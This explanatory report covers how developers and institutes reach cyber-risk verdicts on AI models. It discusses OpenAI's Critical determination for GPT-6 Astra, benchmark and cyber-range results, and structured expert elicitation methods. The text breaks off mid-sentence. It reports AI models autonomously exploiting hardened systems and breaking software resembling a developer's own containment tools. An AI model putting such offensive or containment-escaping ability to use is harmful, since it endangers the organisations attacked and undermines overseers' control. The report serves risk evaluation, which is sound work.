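# Structured expert elicitation for overall judgments of AI cyber risk

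## Cyber evaluation results and the verdict drawn from them

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, recording and combining experts' estimates of something that nobody can measure directly. Risk analysts have long used it in fields such as nuclear safety, where serious accidents are too rare for them to estimate the risk from past cases, but its use in artificial intelligence is recent. Companies that build advanced AI models, and the government institutes that test them, now have to judge from conflicting test results how dangerous each new model would be as a hacking tool. A cyber risk verdict is their overall judgment of how dangerous a model's offensive cyber abilities are, often given as above or below a written threshold.

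In August 2026, OpenAI suspected that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest danger level in the company's rulebook, and it paused some of its own work on the model until security was adequate. Four weeks later it released Astra with limits on the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI and two outside testers published a good deal about what Astra could do, so the case helps show how far test results can settle such a decision and how much depends on judgment.

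### The steps of an intrusion and the tests that cover them

An attack on an organization's network is a series of smaller tasks, though real attackers skip some steps and return to earlier ones. The attacker first studies the target from outside, then gains a foothold (initial access), which might come from a stolen password or a flaw in a server that faces the internet. From there the attacker usually has to gain more rights than the first machine grants (privilege escalation), collect passwords and keys, and move from machine to machine (lateral movement) until reaching something valuable, such as research files to copy or backup servers to encrypt for ransom. The attacker must do all of this without setting off alarms, which security people call evasion.

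Many of those steps depend on a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. A hardened target is one whose owners have closed the easy routes in and turned on the available protections.

The simplest test of a model's hacking ability is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained puzzle solved by finding a hidden string, the flag. The model might have to break a badly built cipher or find the hole in a small web application. Scoring is automatic, but each puzzle covers at most one step of an intrusion and is known in advance to be solvable. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists the format's weaknesses as poor realism, limited complexity and little representation of defensive monitoring. Many of these puzzles are also now too easy for models.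 According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports OpenAI's safety tests of the model, the company has retired its internal CTF set because recent models had saturated it, scoring too close to the maximum for the set to tell them apart.

Exploit benchmarks use real software. ExploitBench, one of the main ones, contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets the source code, a short description of the bug, the patch that fixed it and the usual debugging tools, and has to turn the bug into an exploit. A grader checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the machine. A model earns full credit for a vulnerability if it achieves arbitrary code execution in any of five attempts. ExploitGym is larger, with 869 challenges covering ordinary C and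 C++ programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. It is also stricter, because it gives no credit for partial progress and a judging agent has to confirm that the model used the intended flaw and no shortcut. Both benchmarks give the model the flaw at the start, so they measure exploit writing and provide little evidence of whether a model can find a way into an organization.

A cyber range comes closer to that. It is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds its own ranges. One of its earlier ones, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. Average steps completed captures partial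 progress, although completing 20 steps is not necessarily twice as hard as completing 10. AISI's ranges have also lacked much of what protects a real company. AISI listed active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for triggering alerts as missing.

In all of these tests the model works alone, whereas a human uplift study tests people who use it. The organizers give comparable groups the same task, let one group use the model, and compare results. The difference is the uplift, which is how much access to the model raises an attacker's success, reach or number of attempts above the baseline, meaning the level without useful AI help. These studies provide the most direct evidence about misuse, but they are slow. The organizers have to recruit participants with the right level of skill, and the developer may have a newer model by the time the results are in.

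None of the four kinds of test measures real-world damage. A model that can solve a challenge won't necessarily leave a hospital unable to open its records, because that also depends on the attacker's intentions, the safeguards on the public version of the model, the defender's competence and a fair amount of luck. The inference gap is the difference between what a test measures and the real-world outcome that someone has to judge. Anyone who gives a verdict on cyber risk has to infer the second from the first.

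### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. For cybersecurity, the framework has a High level and, above it, a Critical level. OpenAI had placed Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. A model is Critical if, with no human help, it can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

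Almost every noun in those two sentences has a qualifier that requires interpretation. The wording doesn't specify how many is "many", whether a browser still counts as hardened with one layer of its protection off, or how original a strategy must be to count as novel.

OpenAI's position changed in three steps. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted at the time that this position was preliminary and not yet a classification. OpenAI still acted on it, because a "cannot rule out" rule applies when there is doubt, even without proof. It restricted network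 access, added encryption for the model's weights, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and stopped internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

The second step came 25 days later, on September 1, when OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had gathered more evidence and now believed that Astra "meets" the threshold. Astra was the first model the company had judged to do so. OpenAI released the model on September 3 and repeated the determination in its *Safety overview* (2026).

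### What the tests of Astra showed

Most of the scores in the table below come from the system card and OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and evasion results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, an AI security company that tested the model in cooperation with OpenAI.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
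| ExploitBench | Exploit known V8 flaws, with partial credit | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit recent V8 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Fully exploit known flaws in many kinds of software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code, in one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software that resembles OpenAI's own containment tools | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
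| FrontierCyber, Easy | Attack real products with no planted flaw | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | Same | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | Same | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | Same | none of 7 | none of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a multi-stage operation | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |

OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen many of the original ExploitBench flaws during training (contamination), which may explain the apparent contradiction between the first two rows. In one task described in the system card, Astra received the description and patch for a 2023 vulnerability but failed to build a working exploit from it. It then recalled a different vulnerability, from 2024, and used that one to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39% on that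 set.

The whole drop should not be attributed to memorization, because the two versions differ in more than age. The original gives credit for intermediate milestones, whereas OpenAI describes the newer one in terms of arbitrary code execution, both in V8 alone and in official Chrome releases for Linux. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so the best possible score could be well under 100%, and nobody has said what it is. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, an ability the percentage does not measure. OpenAI notes that the older model, Sol, scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns per task and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times the first figure and a little over three times the second.

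FrontierCyber's challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and Irregular sorts them by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, though Sol only slightly. Either chance played a part, or the tasks people expect to be hard are hard for different reasons than the ones that stop a model. In either case, the difficulty labels are a kind of expert estimate, and here they did not put the tasks in the right order.

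Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and this is the finding that bears most on OpenAI's threshold. One of Astra's exploits ran code inside a common browser, but the browser's content sandbox, which confines web pages, was disabled for the test. Under ordinary settings, the attacker would have needed a second exploit to get past it. OpenAI's expert-led assessments, by contrast, produced working exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both reports can be true because the targets and conditions were different, but the difference in results matters because both of the Critical conditions depend on targets being "hardened".

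### The Zero Energy result

On December 1, three months after OpenAI's determination, the British institute AISI published a much stronger result. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate Windows environments for corporate, management and research systems, with single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic and endpoint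 protection. The model starts on a separate machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. Its goal is to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research environment. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate route to the objective, and the models received only the objective. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

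Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. The forecasters had spent five months building the network and knew its defenses well.

Several features of the test made the models' work easier. AISI ran them with their cyber safeguards off. The range had automated protection but no human or AI security team watching it. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections, including the one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation. A setup error in the range's router let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI calls this starting point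 "assumed compromise" in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error matters for the verdict because OpenAI's second condition refers to end-to-end attacks, and the models could skip part of the beginning.

The results may also understate the risk. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve on them, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, was more reserved. He warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that a model could get past a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security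 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports this warning and his remark that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI considered that the models' behavior on the range supports OpenAI's Critical rating. That seems fair, because the models were given only an objective, ran their own experiments and built tools as they went, which is close to what the second condition describes. The run counts can't show how much the setup error, a misconfigured router, should weaken that conclusion, and neither AISI nor anyone else has a method for working it out.

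### Why no formula gives the verdict

If OpenAI had used a fixed score rule, the verdict on Astra would have depended on the test it chose. A rule requiring 90% on ExploitBench would have put Astra over the threshold, and a rule requiring one Elite task on FrontierCyber would have kept it under. Averaging the scores would not solve this, because the percentages count milestones pooled over five attempts in one test, complete exploits of a specified flaw in another, and whole operations in a third. A score on one test also does not predict the score on another. Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench but failed Zero Energy every time, while Astra scored about 20 points higher on ExploitBench and succeeded in every Zero Energy run it finished.

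There is still a decent case for numerical thresholds, because a company that commits to a number in advance cannot easily abandon it when a launch date is near. But the tests do not last. Any threshold that OpenAI had fixed for its CTF set would now refer to a test it no longer runs, and contamination can raise a model's score past a threshold without any gain in ability.

OpenAI's system card sets an "indicative threshold" for each of its tests of the most dangerous biological abilities, but none for its cyber tests. In one biology test, the model predicts how mutations change a protein's function. The threshold is 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI chose the threshold through rounds of internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts, and admits that this was difficult. Expert judgment therefore also plays a part in the biology assessment, but at an earlier stage, when the threshold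 is set. The cyber section describes the tests, reports the scores, and states that OpenAI believes, based on its evaluations, that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

### Who decided, and what they published

The subject of that statement is "we", as in the August and September announcements. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, and the researcher Fouad Matin briefed reporters for the company, but the briefing does not show who made the judgment. OpenAI was more specific about who decided whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided. Both drew on an internal report, of which the public has a summary. In its account of the cyber tests, OpenAI names no person or committee that decided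 the earlier question of whether the model had Critical abilities.

OpenAI published a lot of evidence, including facts that weaken its own headline scores, but it did not explain how it got from that evidence to its verdict, so readers cannot retrace the reasoning. It says in plain language that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This follows the first Critical condition fairly closely, but OpenAI never states that it relied on that condition. It gives no probability, and it does not explain how it weighed Irregular's negative finding against its own experts' successes or say whether anyone inside the company disagreed. Outsiders also cannot tell which new evidence changed the verdict from "cannot rule out" to "meets" between August 7 and September 1. The verdict may well be right, and Zero Energy makes it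 look more plausible than it did in September.

Other developers have defined their thresholds differently. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework based its cyber threshold on uplift, meaning that a model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company tested for a lower alert level first, as an early warning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold in mid-2025, but listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating with outside experts. For dangers that did have formal thresholds, the policy left the final determination to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Both companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force. A model that breaks into a cyber range alone gives nearly direct evidence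 on OpenAI's conditions, which concern what the model can do unaided, but it takes several more inferences to judge from the same result whether the model meets a threshold about added harm.

### What structured elicitation would add

OpenAI's published account of the Astra verdict describes no formal expert panel, no rounds of independent estimates as in the Delphi method, and no weighting of experts by their past accuracy. It is less certain whether any developer or institute has ever published a cyber verdict reached with such methods, because companies disclose only part of how they decide. In 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that models AI risk, ran a pilot in which experts estimated an attacker's chance of making working malware, and a nine-person Delphi study on ransomware. Those panels estimated quantities within attack scenarios, not whether a particular model had crossed a developer's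 threshold.

A structured panel on Astra would have started from the same evidence. The organizers would first write a question precise enough to answer, defining "many" and "hardened" in advance. Every expert would receive the same file of results and caveats, including the contamination problem and Irregular's disabled sandbox. Each would then privately give an estimate, the lowest and highest values they find credible, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They would see one another's reasons without names attached and could revise their estimates. Finally, the organizers would combine the estimates using a rule chosen in advance and keep the whole record, including any dissent.

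The procedure is meant to protect the judgment from familiar distortions, such as the pull of a striking first number or the influence of the most senior person in the room, and to leave a record that others can check. It adds no new evidence about the model and does not guarantee that the experts are right. AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was wrong even though the forecasters were very well informed, and a panel answering the same question in the summer of 2026 could easily have been wrong too. However, the panel's members would have recorded their individual probabilities and reasons, and the organizers could have scored the forecasts in December.

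## Writing the question and choosing the evidence experts see

Experts can only give useful numbers for quantities with a definite meaning, such as the probability of an event, the number of attacks in a year or the cost of one attack. If the organizers of a panel on Astra asked only how risky the model is, one expert might picture a teenager attacking a school and another an intelligence service inside a power company's network. Both could answer "very" and mean different things. The organizers could not average such answers, and no later event could show who was right.

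In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a report on SaferAI's malware pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a question that seemed definite enough but wasn't. They asked how likely a cybercrime group was to succeed in creating malware with a language model if a particular CTF task was the hardest one the model could solve. They specified in advance that the victim was an S&P 500 company, that the group had already got in through spear phishing (deceptive messages written for a specific person), that it could use the model's full abilities in any way it liked, and that its chance of success without the model was 25%.

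The experts still had to ask what level of defense to assume, how well the average group could use a language model, and how long the group had. The question also did not specify whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, or whether it needed one attempt or several. The organizers noticed that experts were making different assumptions. After the workshop, they dropped the answers of two of the seven experts because those two had misread the question.

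Any of these points can greatly change an estimate. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. The 88% figure is relevant for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the 10% figure for one whose first failure sets off an alarm. Access to the model matters too. The pilot's experts estimated the chance of success only for a group that had access. Suppose they estimated 40%. If half of all such groups failed to get around the model's safeguards and fell back to the 25% baseline, the overall chance would be 32.5%.

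A usable question specifies the attacker, the target, the defenses, the time allowed, the access to the model and how reliably the model has to succeed. For OpenAI's first Critical condition, the attacker is the model itself, working without human help. The organizers might name 20 browsers, operating systems and server programs, all with default protections on. They could ask in how many of these products Astra would find an unknown flaw and build a working exploit, given two weeks, $10,000 and five attempts per product. Before anyone answered, the organizers would have to decide how many products count as "many".

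### SaferAI's six-step risk model

One precise question covers only a small part of the danger, so SaferAI models a whole attack and asks experts about its parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure in six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

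The modelers begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their example categories allow 560 combinations. They keep nine scenarios, leaving out combinations that are unrealistic, historically rare, too similar to one another or unlikely to get much help from AI. In one of the nine, a criminal group with roughly the resources of ten experienced professionals breaks into a small company through an internet-facing application. The group steals the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

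The second step is to break the scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The modelers split the probability further using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, or tactics, such as initial access and lateral movement. They include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. They sometimes leave out evasion because the probabilities for the other steps already reflect whether the attacker stays hidden, and including it would count the same obstacle twice. Where a tactic has several methods, they specify how the methods combine. With two independent methods that each work 30% of the time, the attacker's chance is 9% if both have to work, 51% if the attacker can try both and needs only one, and 30% if there is time to try only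 one.

The modelers next set the baseline, which is the value of each factor in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They take it from historical rates and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviews it. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they falsified three probabilities in a set of twelve, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the set to one expert, who objected to all three. The test involved only one person, but any organizer could repeat it with little effort.

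In the fourth step, the modelers choose indicators, which are measurable facts about an AI model from which experts can infer the factors. They regard red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive evidence, but they used benchmarks because these are cheaper and work for many models. They wanted benchmarks that researchers respect, that have realistic tasks which can be ranked by difficulty, and on which the best models still score well below the maximum. From more than 20 candidates they chose Cybench, which has 40 CTF tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. Neither covers social engineering (tricking people), so experts had to extrapolate for that part of an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already do 55% of Cybench in 2025, so a panel judging Astra would need something much harder.

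Experts do most of their work in the fifth step, the mapping. They take one factor, such as the probability of initial access, and estimate it for about five hypothetical models, each able to solve a harder task than the last. This time, "can solve" is defined as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Interpolating between the answers gives a curve, so when a new model appears, the modelers can look up its benchmark result and read the factor off the curve. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert would have to make 50 estimates per round. To reduce the load, the modelers skip any factor with a baseline probability of 85% or more.

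Finally, a computer draws values at random from the ranges the experts gave, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible annual damage for the scenario.

### The arithmetic of an attack

The central formula is a simple product:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product, a chain of conditional probabilities over the steps of the attack. For three steps, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

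P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2)

In practice, SaferAI asks experts to estimate each step conditional only on the one before it. The example below starts from the ransomware panel's baseline of 10 attackers making 200 attempts each. The other numbers are invented.

| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 300 |
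| Getting in | 20% | 30% |
| Spreading through the network, given entry | 50% | 50% |
| Encrypting the data, given spread | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7.5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 100 | 270 |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Annual harm | $40 million | $108 million |

Annual harm rises to 2.7 times its earlier level, even though none of the entries an expert would estimate rises by more than half. Errors compound in the same way, so an expert who sets all four factors 30% too high overstates the harm almost threefold.

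The word "given" is easy to overlook. In the baseline column, half of the attackers who get in manage to spread, which is 10% of all attempts. An expert who missed the condition might enter 10% for that step. The formula would then apply the 20% chance of getting in to a figure that already includes it, and the estimated harm would fall from $40 million to $8 million.

### The ransom question

The ransomware study contained a mistake of this kind. Its briefing listed a 30% payment rate and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, but the question was about the mean ransom across all successful attacks. An expert could start from $550,000 or multiply the two figures to get $165,000, the average when victims who refuse count as zero. The organizers wanted the average among victims who pay, and the nine human experts answered on that basis.

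*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the study with language models in place of the human experts. It used two panels of five simulated experts, one run on GPT-5.1 and the other on Claude Opus 4.1. In each panel, four of the five started from the product. For the least capable hypothetical AI, the panels' first-round medians were $180,000 and $175,000, compared with $550,000 for the humans. To a reader who saw only these medians, the gap would look like a threefold disagreement about extortion.

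Lorenz and Fritz reran the question, stating explicitly that the amount was conditional on payment. Every simulated panelist's first estimate for the least capable AI now came within 6% of $550,000, and the GPT-5.1 panel stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. For the most capable AI, the Opus panel's first-round median was still higher, at $1 million compared with the humans' $750,000. Since everyone now had the same starting point, this gap came from different estimates of how AI would affect ransoms.

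For the 100 successful attacks in the worked example, ransoms total $16.5 million at $165,000 per attack and $55 million at $550,000. If the risk model already applies the payment rate in a separate step, using an answer of $165,000 applies the rate twice and lowers the total to about $5 million.

Feedback from the rest of the panel made the error worse. One Opus panelist interpreted the question as intended and started at $575,000, but moved to $275,000 after seeing the others' much lower estimates. The panel's written reasons did not show the cause of the error, which Lorenz and Fritz found only in the models' longer reasoning traces. Organizers of a human panel have no such traces, but they can ask each expert to write down the figure they started from and what it is an average of.

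### Steps or a single overall estimate

People who model AI risk disagree about whether to split an attack into steps. The alternative is to show experts everything known about an AI model and ask them to estimate the outcome directly, such as the damage the model is likely to cause in a year.

One argument for asking experts directly about the total risk is that benchmark scores leave out much of what is known about a model. An expert who has read how Claude Mythos Preview behaved in dozens of tests knows far more than its place on a difficulty scale. Organizers could address this by giving experts the full description and still asking about each step, but critics have a more serious objection, which is that multiplying the estimates ignores how the factors affect one another. If ransomware became much more profitable, more criminals would take it up. If losses grew, companies would spend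 more on defense, governments might intervene, and the easiest victims would already have been hit. SaferAI's formula treats the factors as independent, so it omits these effects, but an expert asked about the total can take them into account.

Critics also distrust the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree on every step and still disagree about the overall risk, at least some of them must disagree with how the organizers combined the steps. Organizers who collect only the step estimates won't see that disagreement, and their overall estimate will depend on a model the experts did not choose.

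Defenders of decomposition reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and in some older studies, splitting a problem up improved the estimates. A direct estimate also gives little idea of where the danger comes from, which a company needs to know when deciding which safeguard to build first. Their best argument is that experts misread even the pilot's narrow question, and a question about total damage leaves much more room for each of them to imagine a different scenario. The organizers would see a wide spread of answers and could not tell how much of it was real disagreement. The answers may still average out to something sensible, as guesses from a crowd often do, but SaferAI has not tested this.

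Splitting a question too finely has its own drawbacks, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper. An expert who judges whether a state hacking team will get into a network implicitly allows for routes that an explicit list would miss. When experts estimate very small parts, each may also picture a different mechanism, so the combined estimate may not describe a coherent attack. They therefore stop splitting when choosing the parts would add more error than it removes.

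### GovAI's worm model

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, asked the same people both kinds of question. They studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data as they spread on their own from computer to computer, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017.

Their model is much smaller than SaferAI's. It has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class the authors multiply the probability that it can launch such a worm by the probability that at least one member would be willing to. They then combine the classes:

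P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)

If only two classes of attacker posed a threat, with annual probabilities of 10% and 20%, the combined probability would be 28%. Adding them would give 30%, because it double-counts the years in which both attack. Multiplying the combined probability by the damage of one attack gives the expected annual harm. The model covers only the first major attack, since defenders might improve their security afterwards and other attackers might copy the attack. Stopping the forecast there avoids much of the problem of feedback between attackers and defenders, but doesn't solve it.

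The AI part of the scenario is a good example of a specified question. Respondents had to imagine a study at the end of 2025 in which access to frontier models let 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop "elite exploits" with three months of full-time effort. An elite exploit needs no action from the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least administrator rights, and works on more than 10 million systems. By default, the models had no safeguards and anyone could download them. Halstead and Righetti twice tested their questions on a small group and revised them before the main survey.

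In the first wave, 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) responded. Under the step-by-step model, the AI ability would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from a first major worm. Asked directly, the median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if AI had this ability, 3.5 times the baseline, and the median superforecaster gave 15%, three times the baseline. The two methods gave risks of roughly the same size, but this is weak confirmation because the same respondents answered both sets of questions after reading the same briefing, and the researchers supplied the model's damage figures.

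Another direct question, about the total damage from all such worms in 2026 assuming no further progress in AI, worked less well. The median expert's figure was about $15 billion, but the experts' answers about a $10 billion attack, combined with the authors' range for damage, implied only $2.4 billion. The experts' totals also included smaller attacks, but the authors expected the largest attacks to account for most of the harm and judged the higher figure implausible. Respondents could use everything they knew in both answers, and the results still differed sixfold. This is a reason to doubt that a direct question avoids the errors of a model, and a good reason to ask in more than one way and investigate any gap.

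### The evidence file

Every member of a panel receives the same evidence file, since experts who have read different things can disagree for that reason alone. In the malware pilot, only some of the Cybench tasks came with a description, so Murray and colleagues wrote new descriptions for all five tasks they used and had one of the benchmark's creators review them. Halstead and Righetti gave their respondents a 16-page briefing that left out their own probability estimates, to avoid influencing the answers.

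A practical way to present test results is a table with one row per result, giving what it measured, its main caveats and its source. The rows below are for Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti list the first four results, and the last is the AISI cyber range result from the previous section.

| Result | What it measured | Main caveat | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox, where an earlier model managed 2 in several hundred attempts | Writing exploits for known flaws | The earlier model's exploits worked only with the browser's sandbox removed | Anthropic |
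| Remote control of a FreeBSD server with no action by the victim | Exploiting a hardened system | FreeBSD runs on a small fraction of servers | Anthropic |
| Eight ways to gain the highest rights on Windows | Privilege escalation | The attacker must already have some access | Anthropic |
| Exploits for 18 of 21 newly disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch | Speed once a flaw is public | Says little about finding unknown flaws | Anthropic, through a news report |
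| 3 complete runs in 10 on The Last Ones | A multi-step attack on a simulated network | No active defenders | AISI |

The five rows here have only two origins. An organizer who found the fourth result in the press could easily mistake it for independent confirmation of the first three. All four also came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, so they are limited as evidence about moderately skilled hackers.

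Ignoring such links can greatly distort an expert's estimate. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% probability that a model meets some threshold (odds of 1 to 4) and thinks each favorable result doubles the odds. Four independent results would raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If all four reflected the same underlying fact, they would justify only one doubling, to 1 to 2, or about 33%. Most real cases lie somewhere between, and experts can judge where only if the file shows which results are connected.

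Results from different organizations can also share a weakness. A browser test without a sandbox and a cyber range without defenders both leave out protections a real attacker would face, so even together they provide little information about a fully defended target. Murray and colleagues recommend combining evaluations whose weaknesses are independent, and a column for shared weaknesses would help organizers check whether they have done this. The file also needs rows for failures, such as Irregular's finding that Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, and for abilities that nobody tested.

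Organizers may misjudge which parts of the file matter. Lorenz and Fritz had simulated experts predict how well various AI agents would score on Cybench, and varied what the briefing contained. The correlation between predicted and real scores was −0.22 when the briefing hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, and 0.97 when it included everything. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, while descriptions of the benchmark made little difference on their own. If human experts respond similarly, seeing a famous model's name in the file will lead them to draw on everything they have already heard about it, including results that the organizers left out.

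## Running the rounds of a Delphi or IDEA panel

When experts meet to agree on a number, the first to speak, the most persistent, or the head of a well-known security team can sway the others regardless of the argument, and people who have defended a figure in public don't like to drop it. Polling the experts separately avoids this, but then nobody learns that a colleague misread the question or knows of an attack the rest have missed. Delphi and the methods that grew out of it are meant to let experts exchange information with less social pressure.

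### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked mainly for the US Air Force, developed Delphi in the early 1950s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the original experiment in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), about a decade after running it, because the subject had been secret. Seven experts took the view of Soviet planners choosing American industrial targets and estimated how many atomic bombs would cut US munitions output by a given amount. They answered five questionnaires, roughly a week apart, without discussing the problem with each other. Between rounds, the researchers passed on data that individual experts had requested and factors they had raised, without naming the experts. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and the last from 167 to 360.

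The spread of estimates shrank from a hundredfold to about twofold, but nobody could check whether the final figures were right. Experts may converge because they have learned something or because they are tired of being the outlier, and you can't tell which from the numbers alone.

Lorenz and Fritz list repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction as the core principles of structured elicitation, and trace them to Dalkey and Helmer's paper and a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright. Because of anonymity, experts can abandon a bad estimate without losing face, and they must judge each argument without knowing whether a famous person made it. The feedback is usually everyone's estimates and reasons. Each expert can then revise their estimate, or keep it and explain why.

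*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the two purposes of the rounds as exposing genuine disagreement and reducing artificial disagreement. Disagreement is artificial if, for example, experts' estimates differ because one assumes that the victim's security team works around the clock and another assumes it works only during the day. A single clarifying sentence can remove that difference. If the experts agree on the victim but still disagree about whether a model that can exploit a browser can also move through a network, the disagreement is genuine. Clarification won't resolve it, and the organizers need to report it.

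### The IDEA protocol and its four-part question

Both SaferAI panels used IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified Delphi. Victoria Hemming and colleagues describe it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018).

Each expert first reads the evidence alone and sends the organizers a private estimate with reasons. The facilitator then shows the group all the estimates under code names and leads a discussion, which can be by email, by phone or in person. The facilitator asks why the highest and lowest estimates are so far apart, checks that everyone read the question the same way, and invites evidence against the group's prevailing view, but does not push for agreement. After the discussion, each expert privately gives a second estimate. The organizers combine the second estimates with a mathematical rule, so the panel can produce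 a result even if nobody has changed their mind.

IDEA also prescribes how to ask for a number. For a quantity such as the share of break-in attempts that succeed, the expert answers four questions in this order:

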